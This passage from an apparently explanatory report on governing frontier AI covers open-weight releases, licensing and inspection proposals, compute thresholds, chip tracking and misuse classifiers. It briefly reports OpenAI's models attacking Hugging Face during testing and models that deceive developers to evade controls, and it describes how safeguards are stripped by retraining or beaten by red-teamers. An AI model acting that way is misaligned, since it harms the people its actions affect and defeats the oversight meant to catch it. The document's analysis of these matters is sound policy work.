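Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals reveals little. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text about biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones and did about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats,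 far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. An attacker with the right scientific papers could therefore restore some of the ability, and an agent could search for the papers itself. These models were also small, and a much more capable one might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because much of the knowledge an attacker needs is also needed to repair software.

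Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model's safeguards in place when someone retrains it. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the weights so that the attack works less well. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported that their version withstood thousands of steps of hostile retraining. But when Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined it and a similar method, they found that modest changes to the attack broke the protection in many cases. The defender has to anticipate every kind of retraining, because an attacker who has the weights can keep trying in private until something works. So far these methods have made attacks harder, but nobody has shown that they stop an attacker who keeps trying.

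A developer can also release a hosted version first, see how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the problems look manageable. This delay helps society as a whole only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. If one company waits a year and its competitor waits four months, attackers get the capability after four months. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more the delay depends on whichever publishes first.

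Sites that host downloads are easier to regulate than their users. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues counted nearly 35,000 downloadable image models adapted to depict a particular real person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the models depicted women. Most were on one site, Civitai, which banned such models in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. By July, users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

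A duty to remove such models would still make them harder for casual users to find, which is worthwhile when the harm is frequent and moderate. It would do much less to stop someone looking for a model that could help with a weapon, because that person would need only one copy on a file-sharing network.

### The case for openness and the marginal risk test

Published weights have uses that a hosted service can't easily match. A hospital can analyse patient records on its own machines without sending them to another company. A small country or business doesn't lose its tools if an American provider raises its prices or closes its account. When a hosted model's safeguards hindered Hugging Face's defenders in July, they could switch to an open one. Safety research also benefits. Arditi's discovery about refusals required access to the models' internal activity, and the same access lets researchers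 look for better safeguards.

Releasing models openly also spreads power. If only three companies could run capable AI, their managers would decide what everyone else could use it for. That would reduce misuse by many people but increase the danger from those companies, particularly that a few people would use AI to seize control. An open model some months behind the frontier might not stop them, but their opponents would depend less on the companies' AI.

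Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to compare these benefits with the harms. They ask for the marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst has to:

- identify a specific threat, including who would carry it out;
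- describe the existing risk and the existing defences without open models;
- show evidence that open models add to that risk;
- consider how easily society could defend against the addition;
- state the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Many earlier claims fail this test. Showing that an open model can explain how a germ spreads means little if a library book explains it just as well. Kapoor and his co-authors found that most of the studies they reviewed had skipped some of these steps. When they applied the test themselves, they found clear evidence that open image models had increased non-consensual sexual images. They found much weaker evidence of added danger from automated searches for software flaws, and those searches also help defenders.

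Their framework influenced American policy. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet.

The test can miss risk that builds up over many releases. As with the comparison of Beam and Kimi K3, each new model may add little to the last while the total risk rises a great deal. An analyst can correct for this by also comparing the new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2022. The difference in reversibility is harder to correct for. If a hosted model and an open one now give equally dangerous answers, the open one adds little by this measure, but the provider can later repair the hosted one. The test should therefore compare what attackers will be able to do over several years, which would make it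 more accurate but its results much less certain.

A government can wait for evidence of added harm before acting on fraud or deepfakes, because it will still have time to respond. Waiting for proof about a mass-casualty weapon could mean waiting for the attack, but accepting mere possibility as evidence would justify banning almost anything. The trials with beginners are valuable because they can reveal some of the added risk before anybody is hurt.

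### The SAFE AI Act and open weights

The argument became political in July 2026, when the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models, largely because of worries about Chinese ones. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models. Techdirt, a technology site that strongly opposes such restrictions, reported that OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so within days, while Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Techdirt's Mike Masnick argued that the conditions the company wanted would remove most of what makes open models useful. Each side had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic has never released one.

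The same difficulty arises with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, a House bill from two Democrats and a Republican. Its safety standards and liability rules, more than any outright ban, would determine whether developers could still publish powerful open-weight models in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft that would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

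A standard could exclude open-weight models without mentioning them, by requiring developers to show that they can monitor every use or shut down every copy. Many open-weight models would pass if developers instead had to show that a model stayed below some level of danger even after someone retrained it to cause harm, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided the problem by applying its shutdown requirement only to copies under the developer's control. The federal standards could do the same, but officials would write them after the law passed, so developers can't yet know whether open-weight models could meet them.

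Liability could have the same effect as a ban on publishing model weights if developers remained liable for how others used their models. A company that hosts its model can see when an agent starts to misbehave and stop it, but once it publishes the weights, there may be a million copies in use, some of them altered, and it can't stop any of them. If it were liable for the harm done by every copy, a cautious company wouldn't publish. The effect would be much smaller if the developer's liability ended once somebody else changed the model or removed its safeguards. But most operators won't change the model, and they are best able to limit what an agent can access, so a fair rule would probably have to divide responsibility between them and the developer.

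The law's effect also depends on which models it covers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe it as a set of safety requirements for frontier AI. If the threshold for "frontier" rose as models improved, an open-weight model some months behind the leading ones might escape the strictest rules, and the law would do little about dangerous abilities that had already spread. A fixed threshold would cover more developers every year, including universities and small companies that could not afford the tests.

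Congress also has little power over a Chinese company that publishes weights on a Chinese site. It could punish American companies for hosting or using the weights, but criminals would download them anyway. A strict rule might therefore remove American open models and leave people dependent on foreign ones that never had to undergo American testing. This is a good argument against rules that only American developers would follow, though it is weaker for rules covering abilities that no foreign model has yet.

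The bill's text may still change. Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, asked experts for comments in November, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If costs fall fourfold a year, matching today's best models will cost an eighth as much by then. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halt orders, however, would start almost immediately. An order could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model, but it could not recall one that people had already downloaded.

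## Licensing and inspecting developers

An emergency halt order, such as the one in the SAFE AI Act, works only if an official recognises the danger in time. Under licensing, a company needs permission before it acts, and the authority can refuse that permission or later withdraw it. For example, a drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

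Licensing requires a company to get government approval before it releases a model. Several weaker rules resemble licensing but let the company release without approval. Registration requires it to tell the government that the model exists. Disclosure rules require it to publish information such as test results, but bad results don't block the release. Under voluntary testing, officials can try the model before release if the company agrees. Liability makes the company pay for any harm the model causes after release.

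A power to block releases is closer to licensing, but if the regulator does nothing, the company can release its model, whereas under licensing it would have to keep waiting. An understaffed agency would therefore delay safe models under licensing, and let dangerous ones through if it only had the power to block them.

### What a licence depends on

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the best-known early case for regulating the strongest models before they cause harm. They gave three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and the abilities soon spread to others. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards. The enforcement options they considered included an authority that could punish violations and licensing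 for the release, and possibly the training, of models.

Licensing depends on only a few developers being able to train a frontier model, which is true at present because the inputs are scarce. Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose proposal is discussed below, put the number in the United States at five to ten firms, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The objection is that any given ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year, so the number of firms needing a licence would keep growing. A supporter can reply that a licence is meant for abilities that nobody has had before. That is a good reply for a model that might escape its developer's control, but it means accepting that licensing will eventually stop working against an ability such as helping a novice make a pathogen.

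Testing also has to reveal the danger. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses. A regulator that tried it 10,000 times would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing this at all, but it would happen about 10,000 times a week in a service answering a billion requests a week. Testers can improve their odds by looking for situations likely to bring out the behaviour. The regulator can also withdraw a licence when users find something the testers missed, though this achieves little if the developer has already published the weights.

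Testing a model can be dangerous. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a licence required only for release would have come too late. Anderljung and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. The stricter practices they suggested included assessing risk before training begins and avoiding large jumps in ability from one model to the next. A regulator could make both of these conditions of a licence to train.

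The government then needs staff who can understand the results. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX and approved the aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would be under even more pressure to rely on the companies, because they employ most of the people who understand their models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for governing frontier AI, warned that a testing requirement would be only as effective as the staff and tools of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But it added that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

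Testers need independence from politicians who could influence the results, as well as from the companies. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to operate independently within the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but a company that failed a test would have reason to wonder whether politics affected the outcome.

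The last premise is that the government can enforce a refusal to grant a licence. It probably can against a large domestic company. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, the public lost access to them, even though no licensing law existed. But a company might train in secret or move abroad, and foreign developers would not need an American licence. The reply is that tens of thousands of chips are harder to hide than a company's intentions.

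### Three possible triggers

A licensing law has to state who needs a licence, and many proposals decide this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's vetoed SB 1047 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. A developer can estimate both figures before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply.

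*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it has more time to work on an answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold for training compute also ignores the compute a model uses to answer questions.

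Compute is also hard to count. Developers now use models to write training examples for other models, and a law would have to specify whether that compute counts. It would also need rules for training runs that fail and restart, and for models that keep learning after release. A company could exploit any unclear rule to stay under the threshold, and two states could count the same model differently.

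A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, such as an ability to break into well-defended computers. This approach comes closest to what people worry about, and it would catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But a developer would find out whether the law applies only after building the model, and people disagree about which test results are dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that an important purpose of regulation is to gather evidence before the danger is clear, which a law can't do if it applies only after that point.

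Their alternative is to regulate companies, for example every company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their products change too quickly for rules about each one. The law would cover everything such a company did, including how it protected its research secrets and whether it watched for employees sabotaging its safety systems. It would have covered OpenAI in July regardless of whether the models were on sale or how they were trained.

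The company trigger is the best of the three for risk from a few developers, because many of the dangers come from how a laboratory operates. But a small company could copy a large one's methods, build a dangerous model cheaply and publish it without reaching the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose their trigger as the only form of AI regulation, and a capability test could cover such models for the few abilities that officials can define well.

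Some laws combine computing and revenue thresholds. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large one, with more duties, if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. A well-funded company with little revenue could therefore train an enormous model and have no duties as a frontier developer under the federal draft, though it would still have some in California.

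### Finding an unlicensed developer

The size of a frontier training run makes it hard to hide. If a run needs C operations and each chip performs r operations a second, the number of chips that can finish it in t seconds is

n = C / (r · t)

An Nvidia H100, a common chip for AI training, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of these chips 90 days. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $139 million.

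A cloud provider can hardly overlook such a customer, but it may not know who the customer is. Know-your-customer rules, modelled on those for banks, would require the provider to verify the customer's identity and purpose before renting out so many chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The provider could tell from the amount of computing and the pattern of use when to ask questions, without reading the customer's data.

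A developer could divide the run among ten providers, each of which would see an order for about 3,200 chips. Each order would still be large but less conspicuous, and somebody would have to combine the ten reports to recognise a single project. The developer could also place each order through a shell company. These tricks make the run slower and more expensive but not impossible, so the checks would work best if providers reported large orders to one authority. Developers could still use providers in countries that didn't take part.

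Companies that own their chips never go through a cloud provider's checks. Governments would have to track the chips, starting with the manufacturer's sales records. Those records can become outdated as soon as someone resells or moves a chip. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of this, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged an earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped there.

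Chips could also report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip can't seem nearer unless someone has copied the secret code that identifies it. This could show that a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia was no longer there. It wouldn't show what the chip was computing, and a chip that stopped answering might have been moved to China or might have broken.

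These methods stop working as the amount of computing needed falls. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls to a quarter each year, the $139 million run will cost about $2.2 million after three years. Many ordinary businesses spend that much on computing, so a provider would have to investigate thousands of customers to find one dangerous project. The checks also reveal little about someone who downloads a finished model and runs it on a few chips.

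### What inspection involves

A registered or licensed company may still break the rules, or may not know that its safeguards are failing. Inspectors can detect either problem only if they have access to the right people and records. OpenAI set the limits of the outside study of the Hugging Face attack, but a law could let auditors choose what to examine.

The government could also regulate the auditors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the government license private bodies called independent verification organisations, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The government could then remove an auditor that was too lenient. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later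 collapsed.

Auditors would also see valuable secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the Great American AI Act's audits for this reason in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection is fair, since a leaked training method could help competitors and foreign governments, but it is a better argument for strict confidentiality rules for auditors than for having no audits.

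Evaluators who work inside an AI company can notice things that an annual audit would miss. Senator Adam Schiff called for such monitors, and for them to be truly independent, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and normally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't become too close to the staff. AI evaluators would face the same risk, and the company they were inspecting might also offer them a much better paid job.

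If each developer needed 20 evaluators, five frontier developers would need 100. A thousand developers would need 20,000, and the world may not have that many qualified people. Embedded inspection is therefore a practical way to address risk from a few developers, but it would not work for supervising everyone who could modify an open-weight model.

Incident reports cost much less than evaluators, but their value depends on how the law defines an incident. California's office decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet its threshold. The June federal draft was broader in one respect, because it would have required companies to report some near misses in which nobody was harmed. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include. A good definition would cover both near misses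 and deception, because a model that hides its actions may cause no visible damage until much later.

Regulators can also ask for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model can't escape because it has no internet connection, and cite the results of escape attempts. An inspector can then challenge each step of the argument, which is more useful than ticking items on a list. But people preparing a safety case can miss flaws they don't want to see. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, and an official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

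An employee may be the only person who can tell an inspector that the company is hiding something. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. California's SB 53 now forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Such protections cost little and don't depend on the regulator's technical skill, but they can't help with a danger that no employee has noticed.

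### The law in December 2026

No American law requires a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model. The main rules and proposals differ greatly in how binding they are.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | Binding since January 2026 |
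| New York and Illinois laws | Follow frameworks similar to California's | Enacted; New York's takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, secure them, report serious incidents | Binding |
| White House testing framework | Give the government early access to some models | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Hire an external auditor, set internal standards, hold a board review | Voluntary |
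| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Undergo outside verification, without binding federal safety standards | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet federal standards and accept government evaluators | Discussion draft |

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. The law should also produce evidence for better rules later. This approach is sensible when nobody knows which precautions work. But the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework it published, so a company that promises little has few commitments it can be fined for breaking. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller information about serious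 incidents.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Meta declined to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but it is still bound by the act. Developers don't have to wait for approval, so the act is not a licensing law. It also applies mainly to models on the European market, so it may not cover one that a company uses only in its own laboratory in California.

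The federal government began with an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told officials to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model", and its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. Because the test measures hacking ability, a model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking might not be covered.

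The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary in name only. After the June export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It released the model widely only after the administration approved. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, but it had just seen the government remove a rival's models from the market, so it wasn't entirely free to refuse.

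In this respect the framework resembles a licence without the protections a licensing law normally provides. The administration finished it in early August and kept it secret. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who said the country could not regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". A company that doesn't know the criteria can't prepare to meet them or show that officials applied them unfairly. The Center for American Progress suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let the company go to court.

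On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several technology companies agreed to a separate voluntary accord that included independent audits and safeguards against models entering systems they shouldn't (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December and keep its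 promise even if the audit took years.

The bills in Congress would make more of this compulsory. The MONITOR Act would create a true licence by requiring approval before an advanced model is released. Both it and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research.

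The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued, or $365 million over a year. A fine of that size could hurt even a large developer, unlike California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. The July version would also have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they used internally.

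None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor for states to build on. Overriding state laws had support only months earlier. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the damage it did to state law made it worse than nothing. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft in September combined a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. A single national rule would spare companies from following several inconsistent ones, but California could no longer act on its own if Congress set a weak standard or the federal regulator didn't enforce it.

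### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Critics of AI licensing have long suspected that the leading companies want it to keep competitors out. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly called for licences for powerful models in 2023. At least seven of the 24 people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* that year had ties to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

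Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small developers than on large ones. Suppose tests, lawyers and auditors cost every licensed developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent. The large company might be glad to pay if the rule drove the small one out of business.

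A law can avoid much of this by exempting small companies or paying for their tests. It can also set conditions that cost more for companies with more models and computing power. But exempting small companies makes the law less effective against misuse by many people, since a small company can publish a dangerous model too. Governments could exempt small companies from paperwork and routine audits but still require tests for a few very dangerous abilities.

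Capture can also make a regulator too lenient, which may be the more likely result in AI. The companies have more expertise than the government, and experts often move between the two. Dean Ball joined the White House science office after writing the company-based proposal with Ramakrishnan, and by November 2026 he was working at OpenAI. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* had moved to Anthropic by then, and another to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not improper, and a regulator that hired nobody with industry experience would understand very little. But officials who hope to work for a company later may hesitate to refuse it a licence.

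Suspicion of the companies' motives is a good reason to publish the criteria for a licence, explain each decision and let rejected companies appeal. Companies can also lobby to weaken disclosure and liability rules, so abolishing licences wouldn't remove their influence.

### What a developer licence does against diffuse misuse

A licence can reduce misuse through the conditions it sets. The regulator might require a developer to refuse dangerous requests, close the accounts of scammers and protect the weights from thieves. The effect depends on how many misusers rely on licensed models, how many of those the safeguards stop, and how many of the people they stop find a substitute. If s is the share of misuse that goes through licensed models, b the share of this that the safeguards block, and w the share of blocked misusers who succeed in another way, misuse falls by

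s · b · (1 − w)

Suppose 80 per cent of AI-assisted fraud uses licensed models, safeguards block half of that fraud, and half of the blocked scammers switch to an open-weight model. AI-assisted fraud would then fall by 20 per cent. Americans reported $893 million in AI-linked losses in 2025, so a fall of that size would save nearly $180 million a year. These shares are invented, and scammers might adapt further, but even a smaller reduction could justify modest conditions on a few large companies.

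By the same calculation, licensing looks unpromising against a catastrophic attack, because a determined group will try harder to find a substitute. If an equally capable model can be downloaded, w may be close to one and the licence will prevent almost nothing. If no substitute exists, w may be close to zero, and refusing a licence could keep the ability from every potential attacker. Licensing is therefore most useful against diffuse misuse in the months after an ability first appears. Holding back a hosted model might extend that period, because competitors could not train their own models on its answers.

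Refusing to license a new model would do little to stop fraud, because most of the models that scammers need are already on sale. Any benefit would have to come from the conditions on hosted services. A regulator can order a developer to close scammers' accounts, but the developer first has to identify them, which can mean distinguishing a scammer's request for a love letter from another customer's.

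## Monitoring users for misuse

The provider of a hosted model can see every request, but no company could employ enough people to read the conversations of a billion users. So software does nearly all the reading, and staff review only what it flags.

### How a provider looks for misuse

The first check happens while the model is answering. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful, and the provider can stop the answer if the estimate is too high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage, called a probe, is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. It requires almost no extra computation because the model has already produced that activity while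 answering. If the probe's score is high, a second AI model scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

Anthropic tried this on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second model, and the system marked 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal. An earlier version had refused 0.38 per cent. These are shares of all requests, so they aren't quite error rates, but most of the refused requests were probably innocent because very few people ask for help with a nuclear weapon. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the system. They found one serious weakness, but none of them got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

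Some misuse is visible only across multiple exchanges. Translating one love letter is harmless, but an account that sends the same letter to forty people probably belongs to a scammer. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company looks for warning signs that build up over one long conversation or several. The company also uses lists of blocked material and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

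When the software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and look at the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case to investigators, who use structured criteria to assess the risk in more depth.

OpenAI's response to misuse may be mild. The company sometimes blocks an answer or sends the request to a less capable model, SC Media reported, and its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists warnings and limits on access. If the company bans someone, it tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

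The accuracy a check needs depends on what the provider does with the result. If the system wrongly refuses a student's chemistry question, the student loses a minute or two. If the provider wrongly closes a small business's account, the business may be unable to work, and a mistaken visit from armed police can be dangerous. A provider can reasonably refuse an answer on fairly weak evidence, but it needs much better evidence to ban someone or call the police.

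### One user in a million

Suppose 1,200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or one in a million, are planning something terrible. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 1,188 malicious users and about 1.2 million innocent ones. Only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be malicious.

In general, if b is the share of users who are malicious, s the share of those the detector catches, and f the share of innocent users it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged user is malicious is

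s · b / (s · b + f · (1 − b))

When b is much smaller than f, nearly all the flags are false. Catching every malicious user instead of 99 per cent would add only 12 correct flags, while cutting f to a tenth of its value would remove more than a million false ones.

The 99 and 0.1 per cent figures are invented, but they aren't far from what good classifiers achieve on an easier task. When Cunningham and colleagues set their probe to refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in a public collection, about 1.4 per cent of a set of recorded attacks still succeeded. That task was easier because the probe only had to recognise a dangerous answer, not judge what a person intends to do.

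A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave 1,176 malicious users and about 1,200 innocent ones flagged. But if it repeated even a tenth of the first check's false alarms, 120,000 innocent people would still be flagged.

| Check | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Malicious share of flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|
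| First check alone | 1,188 | 1.2 million | 0.1% |
| Second check, independent errors | 1,176 | 1,200 | 49% |
| Second check, repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 1,176 | 120,000 | 1% |

The second check is unlikely to be fully independent of the first. Crime novelists, toxicologists and security researchers ask about the same things as attackers, so both checks will often flag the same innocent people. Human reviewers also know the software has already flagged the conversation, which may make them more suspicious.

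Checks that work differently probably share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers scored recorded attacks, and found that two AI models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the probe. Combining the probe with one of the models protected better than combining the two models. The test covered only missed attacks, but the same reasoning should apply to false alarms.

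Human review on this scale is expensive but possible. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 1.2 million flagged users, the review would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 full-time staff. If the detector produced that many new flags every week, the company would need over 5,000 reviewers. Each reviewer would see roughly a thousand innocent people for every malicious one, and could easily start dismissing every flag.

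Monitoring is better at finding scammers than at finding the rare person planning a massacre, because scammers are more common. If one user in 1,000 were a scammer, the same detector would catch about 1.19 million scammers and wrongly flag 1.2 million other people, so a single check would do about as well as two independent checks did before. For weapons that could kill thousands, a provider can partly avoid having to work out which of the people asking are dangerous by refusing certain answers to everyone, as Anthropic's classifiers are meant to do.

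A government worried about ten AI companies can put evaluators inside every one of them, so it doesn't need a detector. Even if the evaluators wrongly suspected one company in ten, there would be one false alarm, and the company would have lawyers and records to answer it with. Evaluators can still miss what a company hides or hasn't noticed, but they know which companies to inspect.

### Misuse across several accounts and companies

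A user can divide harmful work among innocent-looking requests or providers, so that no single company sees enough to be alarmed. In October 2025 OpenAI described a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that had returned after an earlier ban. It was using ChatGPT to write instructions for video generators that other companies apparently ran. OpenAI could read the instructions but couldn't see the videos.

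Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information, as WhatsApp did when it gave OpenAI the lead on the Poipet scammers. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, and it shares what it learns with partners "where appropriate". The address of a fake online shop is easy to share because it reveals little about any customer. A suspected scammer's name and conversations would be more useful to another provider but much harder to share legally.

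In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits when providers of public communication services may reveal the contents of messages. They may tell the authorities in a life-threatening emergency, but the act has no general exception for warning a competitor. It is unsettled how far the act covers chatbot conversations. European data protection law requires a legal basis for passing on personal data and has stricter rules for data about crimes. Companies that agree with each other not to serve someone may also face claims under competition law. The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared technical signs of a cyberattack, but a romance scam usually leaves no such signs.

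Even without these legal obstacles, sharing names would have drawbacks. If one company wrongly bans a customer and tells the others, the customer may lose access to every major model at once. The companies' checks would also become less independent, since each would treat the others' suspicions as evidence.

Sharing works best against images of child sexual abuse. American law requires providers to report any they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and companies exchange fingerprints of known images. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to the center in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matching fingerprints and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same period. A fingerprint rarely matches the wrong picture, and the picture is almost always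 illegal whoever uploads it, so rare offenders and unclear intentions are much smaller problems here. Nobody could compile a similar set of fingerprints for murder plots, because each plot is described in different words.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

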